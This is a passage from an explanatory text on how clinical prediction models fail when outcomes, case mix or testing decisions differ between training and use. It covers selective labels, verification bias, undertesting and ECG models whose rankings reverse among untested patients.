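Hospitals often have many patient records that lack outcome B. These records are enough to estimate D, but Ben-David and colleagues point out that estimating λ requires recorded values of B, and that a researcher with enough of those would not need a model trained on A.

In their experiments, they treated λ as negligible. They trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on reviews of another. The assumption was reasonable because a classifier that counts praise as positive should work for both books and kitchenware. We can't assume that one model would also work for both death and intensive care.

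Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that no algorithm can get around this. In one of their examples, the training cases and the new cases alternate along a line, like odd and even house numbers, and every training case is a "no". Splitting the line at any single point leaves nearly the same share of each group on either side, so D is tiny. The new cases could all be "no" or all be "yes", and the learner receives the same data either way. Whatever it predicts, its error rates under the two possibilities add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

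The same reasoning applies to rankings. Suppose a score trained to predict death has an AUROC of 0.85 for intensive care admission. If a second hospital had the same patients and deaths but sent to intensive care exactly the patients the first did not, the score's AUROC there would be 0.15. Such a hospital couldn't exist, and medical knowledge rules out many less extreme cases. But that knowledge comes from outside the data and is unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish an AUROC of 0.55 from one of 0.70.

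A modest number of recorded outcomes can show whether a ranking learned for one outcome carries over to another. With about 1,500 visits, 100 of which led to intensive care, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. Because hospitals record intensive-care admission for every visit, any hospital with a score for predicting death can check how well it predicts intensive-care admission.

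Recorded outcomes can also make the old training data unnecessary. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues worked out how best to weight a few examples of the new task against many of the old one. For a linear classifier with 1,600 inputs and a fairly large gap between the tasks, their bound on the error is lowest when the old data is ignored entirely, once there are 3,130 examples of the new task. Fewer are needed if the classifier is simpler or the gap is larger.

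### When the mix of patients changes too

When a model trained to predict death is used on patients as they arrive at the hospital, the mix of patients also differs from the one it was trained on, which can change its performance even if the outcome stays the same. Van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the effect depends on whether the inputs cause the outcome or the outcome causes the inputs.

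Predicting a heart attack in the next ten years from age and diabetes means predicting an effect from its causes. Detecting a stroke on a brain scan means inferring a cause from its effect, because the stroke produced what the scan shows. Van Amsterdam defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same.

- When the inputs are the causes, the change is the covariate shift described earlier. A perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, provided the new setting has no kinds of patient that were absent from training, but its AUROC can change.
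- When the outcome is the cause, the change is a label shift. The AUROC stays the same, but the predicted probabilities become wrong.

Van Amsterdam illustrates both results with a simulated screening programme, general practice and hospital. In the diagnostic version, the disease shifts the average of a single input by one standard deviation, so the angle formula gives an AUROC of 0.76 in all three settings, although the disease affects 20%, 33% and 50% of patients. In the prognostic version, the published parameters imply AUROCs of about 0.70, 0.65 and 0.61 for a model whose probabilities are exactly right in every setting. General practice and hospital patients have the same average risk, one in three, but the hospital patients are harder to rank because their individual risks are closer together.

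Van Amsterdam then looked at 1,170 tests of published heart-disease models on new patients. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts. But only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, and the data lacked the calibration figures needed to check the other half of the theory.

Triage models belong partly to both categories. Age is a cause of later death, but a racing heart is often a sign of the infection or bleeding that may kill the patient, so the illness causes both the input and the outcome. Van Amsterdam compares this to predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, where smoking causes both. In such cases, neither calibration nor the AUROC is guaranteed to stay the same when the case mix changes. When the outcome is intensive-care admission, the inputs do help cause it, because doctors act on the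 vital signs. But hospitals differ in how readily they admit patients with similar signs, which violates the theory's assumption that the link between cause and effect stays the same from one hospital to the next.

Both results also keep the outcome fixed. If a death score's AUROC is stable across ten hospitals, the score ranks patients by risk of death about equally well in all ten, but its AUROC for intensive care could still be high or low.

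With the Boston data, a researcher could separate the change in outcome from the change in population by first testing how well the forest predicts intensive care among admitted patients only. If the forest was trained on all admitted patients, this would change only the outcome. Adding the 222,071 visits that ended without a hospital stay would then change the population. None of those visits led to intensive care, and most of the patients were presumably less ill, so they should be easy to rank below the patients who went to intensive care. If the AUROC fell when they were added, the forest must have given high scores to patients unlike those it was trained on.

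## Outcomes hidden by admission and testing decisions

Researchers can include patients who went home when testing predictions of intensive care, but not when testing predictions of death in hospital, because that outcome is recorded only for admitted patients.

### What a model learns from admitted patients

Let D be the doctor's decision about a patient with inputs X, where D = 1 means admission and D = 0 means going home. Let Y be 1 if the patient would die in hospital if admitted, and 0 otherwise. The record has X and D for every visit but Y only when D = 1. In studies of diagnosis, D is usually the decision to order a test, and Y is the disease the test would reveal. A test such as a biopsy doesn't change the disease, but admission brings treatment that may change the outcome, so here Y has to mean the outcome *under admission*.

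A model trained on the recorded outcomes estimates P(Y | X, D = 1), the risk among admitted patients with given inputs, but a triage nurse needs P(Y | X), the risk among everyone who arrives with those inputs. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the model predicts the outcome only for people whom a human decision-maker has already judged likely to have it.

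Among patients with the same inputs, the death rate of those admitted equals the death rate of all if the admission decision is unrelated to who would die. This can be true even if doctors admit far more of the sick. Suppose a hospital admitted everyone with an oxygen saturation below 92% and a random tenth of the rest. The death rate among admitted patients at each saturation would then hold for all patients at that saturation. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, call this condition "selection on observables" and point out that the data can't directly test it, since a test would need the missing outcomes.

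Doctors must also admit at least a few patients of every kind for a model to learn what happens to them. De-Arteaga and colleagues give an example from the courts, where outcomes are known only for defendants released before trial. In New Hampshire, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so a model may have no outcomes for them. Emergency departments have the same problem with healthy 20-year-olds with sprained ankles, because doctors don't admit them. A model will still estimate their risk of death, but it has to extrapolate from other patients.

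### A cue missing from the record

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients with identical recorded inputs, 200 look grey and clammy, which the doctor notices but nobody writes down. If all 1,000 were admitted, 10% of the clammy patients and 1% of the others would die, or 2.8% overall. The doctor admits 90% of the clammy patients and 20% of the others.

That makes 340 admissions, with 19.6 expected deaths, a risk of 5.8%. Among the 660 patients who go home, the risk would have been 1.3%. A model trained on the admitted patients predicts a 5.8% risk for everyone with these inputs, about twice the correct figure for new arrivals. Training it on more admitted patients would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it. If the nurse recorded clamminess, the model could learn the correct risks, 10% for clammy patients and 1% for the others.

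Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, use Bayes' rule to describe this distortion for heart disease that a heart tracing can't show. Applied to admission, the rule is

odds of death among admitted patients = odds among all patients × a/b

where a is the share of would-be deaths that doctors admit and b is the share of would-be survivors they admit. In the example, a is 70% and b is 33%, so the odds roughly double.

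If a/b is the same for all inputs, every patient's odds are multiplied by the same number, so the order of patients stays correct and only the probabilities need rescaling. But doctors may admit patients with reassuring vital signs only when something unrecorded worries them. Then a/b is largest for the patients whose records look safest, and the model exaggerates their risk most. This makes the ranking less accurate and can even reverse it.

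### How much the recorded outcomes can establish

Suppose doctors admit 40 of 100 visitors and 4 of the 40 die. Had doctors admitted all 100, the death rate would have been 4% if none of the other 60 died and 64% if all of them did. Without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any rate in between.

The lower bound is the share of all visits with a recorded death, and the upper bound adds the share of visits after which the patient went home. The width of the range therefore equals the share who went home, however many visits the database contains. For Boston, the range runs from 0.9% to about 53%.

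The upper bound is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption. A mild one is that patients sent home would have been no more likely to die than those admitted. This lowers the upper bound to 10% in the example and to about 2% in Boston. The assumption is plausible overall, but it could fail for a group of patients whose illness doctors tend to miss.

The AUROC can be even less certain. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80 among the 40 admitted patients and ranks everyone who went home below them. Its AUROC for all 100 visitors is 0.925 if every patient sent home would have survived, and 0.05 if they all would have died. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates such ranges for the average loss in the worst cases and estimates how much collecting more outcomes would narrow them.

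### Why the AUROC usually falls among admitted patients

Even a model whose predicted probabilities are exactly right usually has a lower AUROC among admitted patients than among all arrivals. The example below uses 10,000 invented visits.

| Group | Visits | Risk of death | Deaths if all were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 6,000 | 0.1% | 6 |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |
| High risk | 2,000 | 6% | 120 |

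A model that gives each patient the risk in the table has an AUROC of 0.84 across all visits. If doctors send the low-risk group home, the same model has an AUROC of 0.63 among the remaining 4,000. No other ranking based on these groups could do better. The AUROC falls because the data no longer include the easiest pairs to put in order, those of a high-risk patient who died and a low-risk patient who survived.

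Statisticians call this restriction of range. It also explains why entrance-exam scores can predict grades poorly among students who all passed the exam. The effect depends on which patients are missing. If only the low-risk and high-risk groups remained, the AUROC would rise slightly, to 0.86.

A researcher can check whether a narrow range of risks explains a low AUROC by calculating, from the admitted patients' predicted risks, the AUROC that the model would have if those risks were correct. If the observed AUROC is close to that value and the probabilities are well calibrated, the patients are hard to tell apart. If the observed AUROC is much lower, the model has ranked the patients in the wrong order.

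Restriction of range probably lowered all the Boston AUROCs for death, because Sadhuka and colleagues scored death only on admitted patients. But it can't easily explain the random forest's average of about 0.53, because the regression trained on death was scored under the same restriction and averaged 0.12 higher. Boston's admitted patients also differed widely in risk, and a model with better inputs could have detected those differences. Their death rates imply that a score based only on whether a patient went to intensive care would have an AUROC above 0.8 for death, although hospitals don't have that information at triage.

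### Dropping patients, counting them as survivors or predicting admission

Researchers commonly handle the missing outcomes in one of three ways, and each gives a different risk estimate for the 1,000 patients above, whose true risk was 2.8%.

| Treatment of patients sent home | What the model estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | Risk of death among admitted patients | 5.8% |
| Count them as survivors | Chance of being admitted and then dying | 2.0% |
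| Predict admission instead of death | Chance of being admitted | 34% |

Dropping patients whose outcomes are hidden leaves only correct labels, but the model may fail on kinds of patient missing from its training data. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied this problem with calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where workers choose which reports to investigate. The data showed whether a child was later placed outside the home only if workers had investigated the report. The researchers altered the data so that workers investigated only the reports they had been most likely to pursue, and every other report was truly negative. A random forest trained on the investigated reports gave high scores to some of the others. These errors were visible only when the researchers added the other reports to the test data. In the unaltered data, the forest gave low scores to the reports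 that workers had confidently dismissed, so dropping cases does not always cause this failure.

Counting the patients as survivors keeps every visit in the training data. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) note in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that researchers do the equivalent in many models for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). They define sepsis by laboratory results, so untested patients count as not having it. Researchers usually justify this by saying that a model trained only on tested patients might not work for untested ones.

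The resulting estimate can't exceed the true risk, and how far it falls short depends on which patients doctors admit. Suppose one group has a 4% risk and doctors admit half of it at random, while another has a 3% risk and doctors admit everyone. The model estimates 2% for the first group and 3% for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. If few of the patients sent home would have died, the error is small. In Sadhuka and colleagues' comparisons, the regression that counted hidden outcomes as survival did slightly better in the simulation, and slightly worse in Boston, than the one that dropped them.

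Predicting admission avoids the problem of missing labels, because every visit has an admission decision, and researchers can test the model in the usual way. But the model then predicts what doctors will do, so it ranks patients by risk only to the extent that doctors admit them in order of risk.

### From verification bias to selective labels

Medical statisticians met the same problem decades earlier when they measured the accuracy of diagnostic tests. Doctors are more likely to order a biopsy after an abnormal scan than after a normal one. A study that includes only patients with biopsies therefore gives a biased estimate of the scan's accuracy, an error statisticians call verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a widely used correction in 1983.

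Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with 500 imaginary patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients with a biopsy, the scan was abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, a sensitivity of 91%. It was normal in 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. Begg and Greenes's method assumes that patients with the same scan result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they have a biopsy. It applies the cancer rate observed for each scan result to all patients with that result, which gives the last column. With this correction, the scan detects an estimated 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of 57%, and its estimated specificity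 is 91%.

The two errors almost cancel in the AUROC, which is 0.75 before the correction and 0.74 after it. The chance of cancer after an abnormal scan, 50 in 75, doesn't change. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that such predictive values are unbiased if only the scan result determines who has the follow-up test, but not if doctors also use other information about the patient. P(Y | X, D = 1) equals P(Y | X) for the same reason when testing depends only on the scan result, X.

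The correction can be very unstable. In the example, finding one cancer rather than two among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would raise the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which a tenth had the definitive test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. Their simulation met the method's assumption, so the wide range came entirely from having so few verified patients with low test results.

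*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had verification bias that the investigators had not recognised.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) described this problem for machine learning. Its main example is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that person. Begg and Greenes's correction relies on the recorded test result to explain who is verified, whereas Lakkaraju and colleagues allow for judges who respond to information missing from the data. They use differences between lenient and strict judges to evaluate a model.

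### Unequal testing rates

Chang and colleagues asked what happens when doctors test two groups of patients at different rates and researchers count untested patients as healthy. They call a difference in overall testing rates "disparate censorship". They call it "undertesting" when one group is tested less than another with the same risk, which is harder to establish because researchers need to know the patients' risk.

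In their simulation, a patient had a disease if a score combining ten characteristics exceeded a threshold. Doctors tested everyone whose score exceeded a second threshold, which could be higher for one group, and a random 5% of the rest. The researchers trained models on the test results of 2,000 patients and scored the models against the true disease status of 20,000 others. They repeated this 100 times.

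When the two groups were alike in every other way, unequal testing produced no gap in the model's performance between them. When one group had a higher average risk, undertesting that group widened the gap. With no missed cases, the AUROC was 0.99 in the high-risk group and 0.98 in the low-risk group. When doctors missed 68% of cases in the high-risk group and none in the low-risk group, it fell to 0.90 and 0.85, respectively. Performance fell in both groups because one model had learned from both groups' labels. When doctors undertested the low-risk group instead, the gap was at most about 0.01, partly because that group had fewer cases to miss.

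In another experiment, the groups had the same characteristics on average, but the disease depended on them differently. When four characteristics had the opposite effect in one group and that group faced the strictest testing threshold, the model's AUROC was 0.71 in that group and 0.98 in the other. At the most lenient threshold, the AUROC in the first group was 0.84, so stricter testing accounted for about half of the gap.

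Chang and colleagues also prove that if doctors are always more likely to test patients with higher risk, the model can still learn to rank patients correctly despite the missed cases, although it underestimates everyone's risk. The theory and the simulation both assume that the inputs contain every cause of the disease. The drops in AUROC therefore show that counting untested patients as healthy can worsen the ranking even without unrecorded cues, although their size in this artificial population is weak evidence about real hospitals.

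To measure real testing rates, Chang and colleagues compared 337,630 admissions of White patients with 80,293 of Black patients in MIMIC-IV. Black patients had significantly lower rates for seven of nine common tests, while rates for the other two, troponin T and D-dimer, did not differ significantly. Doctors ordered a basic metabolic panel, which checks blood salts and kidney function, in 63.7% of Black patients' admissions and 71.3% of White patients' admissions. For blood cultures, used to find infections, the rates were 13.0% and 15.2%. The researchers did not adjust for how ill the patients were, so the figures establish disparate censorship but not undertesting.

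### How this differs from censoring by time

The word "censored" comes from survival analysis, where it usually means that follow-up ended before the event of interest. If a patient in a cancer trial is alive when the trial closes after 18 months, her record shows that she survived at least that long, and a longer trial would reveal more. Standard methods, such as the Kaplan-Meier curve, use this partial information and assume that patients who leave the study have the same future risk as similar patients who stay.

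When doctors send a patient home from the emergency department, we have no partial information about whether the patient would have died in hospital if admitted, and longer follow-up won't provide any. The standard assumption that censoring is unrelated to risk is also implausible here, because doctors send patients home when they seem to be at low risk. By contrast, MIMIC's dates of death are censored by time in the ordinary way, because they stop a year after discharge.

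Some cases have features of both. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from an unconscious patient they don't expect to recover. The death is recorded, but nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) describes this as a case of selective labels and relates it to dependent censoring, in which the reason follow-up ends is connected to the outcome. Survival methods that allow for this connection can clarify how the bias arises, but they can't show which patients would have recovered. If researchers count every such death as a failure to recover, their model partly learns which patients doctors didn't expect to recover.

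## How selective testing can reverse a ranking

In November 2026, Schubert and colleagues worked out when cues missing from the record can reverse a model's ranking, and looked for such reversals in models that read electrocardiograms. Three models ranked tested patients well but ranked untested patients worse than chance.

### Heart disease that an ECG can and can't show

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is quick and cheap, so doctors order one on the slightest suspicion of a heart problem. But Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) explain in *Diagnosing Physician Error* that no test in the emergency department can confirm that a heart artery is blocked. That requires cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries, injects dye and looks for the blockage on an X-ray. If the cardiologist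 finds one, they can usually open it on the spot with a small metal tube called a stent, though some patients need bypass surgery instead. Both treatments are forms of revascularisation.

Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and occasionally causes a stroke, so doctors use it sparingly. They sometimes start with a stress test, which checks whether the heart gets enough blood when it works harder. At the large US hospital in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's appendix (2021), about 3% of emergency visits led to either test.

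The term "acute coronary syndrome" covers three related conditions. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association describe them in the *2025 ACC AHA Guideline for Management of ACS* (2025).

- **STEMI** is a heart attack that raises the ST segment, the part of the ECG trace just after each main spike. The artery is typically completely blocked.
- **NSTEMI** is a heart attack without that sign. A blood test detects troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The artery may be only partly blocked.
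- **Unstable angina** is a temporary drop in blood flow, with no significant death of heart muscle that a troponin test can detect.

Many patients with NSTEMI or unstable angina have a normal ECG or only vague changes.

Some researchers prefer to classify heart attacks by whether the artery is blocked, and call those with a blocked artery occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI). *Angiographic prevalence of occlusion myocardial infarction* reports that about a quarter of NSTEMI patients have a completely blocked artery. *Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (Mashiah, Elbassel and Zornitzki, 2026) cites a pooled analysis in which ST elevation detected only 43.6% of acute blockages, while a wider set of ECG signs detected 78.1%. How well an ECG shows a disease therefore depends on who or what reads the trace.

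### Why a normal ECG can predict disease among tested patients

Doctors rarely catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as the patient's description of the pain or a rising troponin level. The patients they do catheterise are therefore more likely than others with a normal ECG to have disease that the ECG doesn't show. A model trained only on the ECGs and results of catheterised patients can then treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

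This is a selection-induced association, a statistical link that exists only among selected patients because selection depended on both quantities. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives an example. Suppose ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population. At an ear, nose and throat clinic, a patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other reason.

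Such links can make an association vanish or change direction. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, discuss data from a symptom-tracking app. Across all users, those on ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report symptoms that suggested COVID-19. Among users who had been tested for the virus, the association disappeared or slightly reversed. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that the groups were selected differently. They also point out that a model trained on tested people can work well for other people tested under the same rules but underperform in the wider population.

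Schubert and colleagues express the ECG problem in a few formulas. Let x measure how strongly the ECG suggests disease. Some patients have detectable disease, whose probability p(x) rises with x. Others have undetectable disease, whose probability u is the same at every x. If doctors tested patients at random, the undetectable cases would add about the same risk to everyone. They would make the outcome harder to predict but would not change how patients rank by risk.

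Now let a(x) be the share of patients with undetectable disease whom doctors test, and b(x) the share they test among everyone else. As with admission, selection multiplies the odds of undetectable disease among tested patients by a(x)/b(x). For the patients left untested, the formula is

odds of undetectable disease among untested patients = u/(1 − u) × (1 − a(x))/(1 − b(x))

When the ECG looks alarming, doctors test nearly everyone, so a and b are almost equal and testing barely changes the odds. When it looks normal, they test mainly patients with another worrying sign, so a is much larger than b, and undetectable disease is more common among tested patients than untested ones.

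Among tested patients, those with an alarming ECG have a higher risk of detectable disease, but those with a normal ECG have a higher risk of undetectable disease. The ranking reverses if the difference in risk is larger for undetectable disease than for detectable disease.

### The simulation at its two ends

Schubert and colleagues checked this reasoning in an artificial population, where x is spread evenly from 0 (a reassuring ECG) to 1 (an alarming one). In the version used here, undetectable disease accounts for 70% of all cases and affects 7 in 22 patients at every value of x. Among the other patients, the chance of detectable disease rises from 5% at x = 0 to 35% at x = 1.

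Doctors also see a cue that the model lacks. It appears in 90% of patients with undetectable disease and 10% of everyone else. Doctors test 90% of patients with the cue. Among patients without it, the share tested rises steadily from 5% at x = 0 to 90% at x = 1.

Consider 22,000 patients at x = 0.

1. Of these, 7,000 have undetectable disease. The cue appears in 6,300 of them, and doctors test 90% of those, or 5,670. They also test 5% of the 700 without the cue, or 35. That makes 5,705 tests.
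2. The other 15,000 patients include 750 with detectable disease. The cue appears in 1,500 of the 15,000, and doctors test 1,350 of those. They also test 5% of the remaining 13,500, or 675. That makes 2,025 tests, and about 101 of these patients have detectable disease.

| Patients at x = 0 | All | Tested | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable disease | 7,000 | 5,705 | 1,295 |
| Detectable disease | 750 | 101 | 649 |
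| Neither | 14,250 | 1,924 | 12,326 |
| Total | 22,000 | 7,730 | 14,270 |
| Share with disease | 35% | 75% | 14% |

The group at x = 1 also has 22,000 patients, including 7,000 with undetectable disease. Of the other 15,000, 35% (5,250) have detectable disease, for a total of 12,250 cases. Here doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have the cue, so tested and untested patients have the same risk, 56%.

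A model that learned the tested patients' risks perfectly would therefore assign a 75% risk to patients with a reassuring ECG and a 56% risk to those with an alarming one. Among untested patients, the true risks are 14% with a reassuring ECG and 56% with an alarming one. The model would also mislead a nurse at triage, before anyone has decided whom to test, because the risk among all arrivals is 35% with a reassuring ECG and 56% with an alarming one.

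Under the formulas, as x increases, the risk among tested patients falls to about 54% near x = 0.7 and then rises slightly, while the risk among untested patients rises throughout. Ranking the untested patients directly by x gives an AUROC of 0.638, so completely reversing that ranking would give 0.362. The model's AUROC among these patients is 0.38, which is close to the value for a complete reversal.

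Schubert and colleagues then varied how selectively doctors tested, from completely random to the fully targeted policy above. At first, more targeted testing slightly improved the AUROC among untested patients, because it removed undetectable cases from that group. The AUROC fell sharply past roughly 40% of the way to full targeting and dropped below 0.5 at about 60%. With fully targeted testing, the ranking was worse than chance once undetectable disease made up more than about 35% to 40% of cases. Neither selective testing nor undetectable disease alone caused a reversal.

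These results come from exact probabilities, so a small sample or a badly fitted model did not cause them. However, they depend on an unusually informative cue and a disease that affects nearly half of all patients. The simulation shows that selective testing can reverse a ranking, but it does not measure how often real testing decisions are selective enough to do so.

### Weighting only works with the hidden cue

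Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. If e is a patient's chance of being tested, the weight is (1 − e)/e. Schubert and colleagues tried this in ten simulated datasets, each with 30,000 patients for training and 30,000 for evaluation. They fitted flexible logistic regressions to the tested patients and scored these models on the untested ones.

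| Training method | AUROC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| All disease, no weights | 0.378 |
| All disease, weights based on the ECG | 0.378 |
| All disease, weights based on the ECG and the cue | 0.638 |
| Detectable disease only, no weights | 0.638 |

Weights based on the ECG changed nothing because every tested patient with the same ECG gets the same weight. At x = 0, where doctors test about 35% of patients, each tested patient stands in for roughly 1.8 untested ones. The weights scale up the sick and the healthy by the same factor, so the estimated risk stays at 75%.

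If the weights also use the cue, these patients get different weights. A tested patient with the cue had a 90% chance of being tested and gets a weight of 1/9, while one without the cue had a 5% chance and gets a weight of 19. The weighted count of patients with undetectable disease is then 5,670 × 1/9 + 35 × 19 = 1,295, which matches the number among the untested patients in the table. The same calculation for everyone else also matches the table, so the estimated risk becomes the correct 14%.

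The correction depends heavily on a small group of patients. At x = 0, the 710 tested patients without the cue are 9% of those tested but receive about 95% of the weight. If doctors had tested no such patients, no weighting could have recovered the group's risk. The calculation also uses the true testing probabilities, which a hospital can't estimate if nobody recorded the cue.

A model trained only on detectable disease ranked patients equally well without using the cue, but its probabilities were less accurate because they left out the undetectable cases. This method also needs labels that separate detectable from undetectable disease, which a record containing only "blocked artery found" or "stent placed" doesn't provide.

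### Three ECG models outside the tested group

The real patients came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a different hospital from the one in the triage database described earlier. Schubert and colleagues compared 2,437 emergency visits that were followed by catheterisation within 10 days to 65,854 that were followed by neither catheterisation nor a stress test.

They started from three models, ST-MEM, ECGFounder and ECGFlow, which other teams had already trained on large collections of ECGs. They then trained these models further on the catheterised patients to predict revascularisation within 10 days. About a third of these patients' visits led to revascularisation in that time.

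Untested patients can't have a recorded revascularisation, because doctors must find a blockage before they can treat it. For these patients, the evaluation target was a major adverse cardiac event within 30 days, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer define as a later diagnosis of heart attack, a cardiac arrest or death. Any of these may follow if a doctor misses a blocked artery.

| Model | Revascularisation, catheterised patients | Cardiac events, untested patients | Death, untested patients |
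|---|---|---|---|
| ST-MEM | 0.770 | 0.478 | 0.442 |
| ECGFounder | 0.745 | 0.422 | 0.396 |
| ECGFlow | 0.740 | 0.381 | 0.387 |

For cardiac events, ST-MEM's AUROC (95% confidence interval 0.454 to 0.495) was much closer to chance than ECGFlow's. When Schubert and colleagues counted only events with a raised troponin level, ST-MEM's AUROC was at chance (0.497), while those of the other two models remained clearly below chance.

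A hospital that checked these models only on catheterised patients would have seen no sign of the failure. It appeared in all three models, so one model's design is unlikely to explain it.

### Models trained on one type of heart disease

If undetectable disease causes the reversal, a model trained on disease that the ECG shows clearly should do better. Schubert and colleagues tested this with data from a hospital in Chongqing, China, where all 18,909 patients had their heart arteries X-rayed and doctors had recorded the type of disease. The researchers trained a separate model for each type and another for STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable angina combined, then applied the models to the Boston patients without further training.

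| Training target | Same target, Chongqing | Revascularisation, catheterised in Boston | Cardiac events, catheterised in Boston | Cardiac events, untested in Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMI | 0.866 | 0.636 | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| STEMI | 0.908 | 0.638 | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| NSTEMI | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Composite | 0.648 | 0.687 | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.486 | 0.402 | 0.310 |

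Of the five models, the composite model was the best at predicting revascularisation among catheterised patients, but it was close to chance at predicting cardiac events among untested patients. The OMI model was the best at predicting those events, although it had looked mediocre on the catheterised patients. Choosing a model by its performance on catheterised patients would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one for untested patients.

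Schubert and colleagues also divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by each model's score. The share of patients with a cardiac event rose from 2.7% in the lowest tenth of OMI scores to 30.5% in the highest. For the unstable-angina model, the share fell from 34.3% in the lowest tenth to 5.7% in the highest. For the composite model, events were more common among patients with very low or very high scores than among those in the middle.

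The composite model's scores therefore contain more information than its AUROC of 0.517 suggests. High scores seem to identify ECGs that show a heart attack. According to Schubert and colleagues, the model also learned a misleading association from patients whom doctors tested despite little sign of disease on the ECG. Unstable angina made up 70% of the composite's cases in Chongqing, so most cases in the training target were patients whose disease is hardest to see on an ECG.

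The NSTEMI model's results make it harder to divide diseases simply into those that show on an ECG and those that don't. NSTEMI often leaves few signs on an ECG that a doctor would recognise, but the model did almost as well among untested patients as the STEMI model. Its AUROC of 0.737 in Chongqing suggests that the ECG contains more information about NSTEMI than doctors detect with the usual criteria.

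Schubert and colleagues suggest that breast screening could have the same problem. Ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer, often appears on a mammogram as specks of calcium. Invasive lobular carcinoma can be invisible on a mammogram, and doctors find it through other scans or an examination. A model trained on the mammograms of women who had biopsies would learn from both cancers, including cases where doctors ordered the biopsy for reasons the mammogram doesn't show.

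### How much of the reversal comes from testing

For the three models trained in Boston, the population and the outcome changed together. Schubert and colleagues report how well these models predicted revascularisation in catheterised patients and cardiac events in untested ones, but not how well they predicted cardiac events in catheterised patients. That result would show how much discrimination the models lost when only the outcome changed.

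The Chongqing composite model's AUROC in Boston fell from 0.687 to 0.573 when the outcome changed from revascularisation to cardiac events among the same catheterised patients. It fell further, to 0.517, when the patients changed too. About two-thirds of the drop came with the change of outcome. This split is rough, because catheterised patients may have had treatment that prevented some events, and an AUROC also depends on how widely patients' risks vary.

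The unstable-angina result has another possible explanation. In the Chongqing data, the numbers of STEMI, NSTEMI and unstable-angina recordings add up exactly to the composite total, so STEMI and NSTEMI recordings were negative examples for the unstable-angina model. The model could have learned to give low scores to ECGs that show a heart attack. That could happen even if doctors tested every patient who came to the hospital.

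The model's results within Chongqing, which supplied its training data, fit this explanation. Its AUROC for the composite there was 0.462, which is below chance. Together with its AUROC of 0.618 for unstable angina and the size of each group, this implies that when a patient with a heart attack was paired with one without acute coronary syndrome, the model scored the heart attack patient higher at most 36% of the time. Selective testing may have worsened the reversal in Boston, but it probably did not cause all of it. The composite model is better evidence for the mechanism, because heart attacks were positive examples in its training data.

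Cardiac events are also an imperfect stand-in for missed disease. They followed 12.7% of the untested visits, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer note that some were unrelated to a heart attack at the time of the visit. Frail patients are a particular concern because doctors may avoid catheterising or stenting someone who is too ill to benefit, and that person may die within a month from another cause. If such patients tend to have abnormal ECGs, a model trained on revascularisation could give them low scores because doctors seldom treat them. Schubert and colleagues excluded patients with certain existing conditions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

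An earlier result shows that training on tested patients doesn't always reverse the ranking. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict test results from most of the information in patients' records, but not ECG traces. They excluded people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer. Among untested patients, those the model rated high-risk had cardiac events more often than clinical guidelines consider acceptable.

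They also had evidence that did not rely on these events as a stand-in. Some hospital shifts tested more patients than others for reasons unrelated to the patients. Patients with a high predicted risk had 34.7% lower mortality over the following year when they arrived during a shift that tested more. The model had therefore identified people who benefited from testing, including some whom doctors would otherwise have missed. Its richer inputs gave it access to more of the cues that doctors used.

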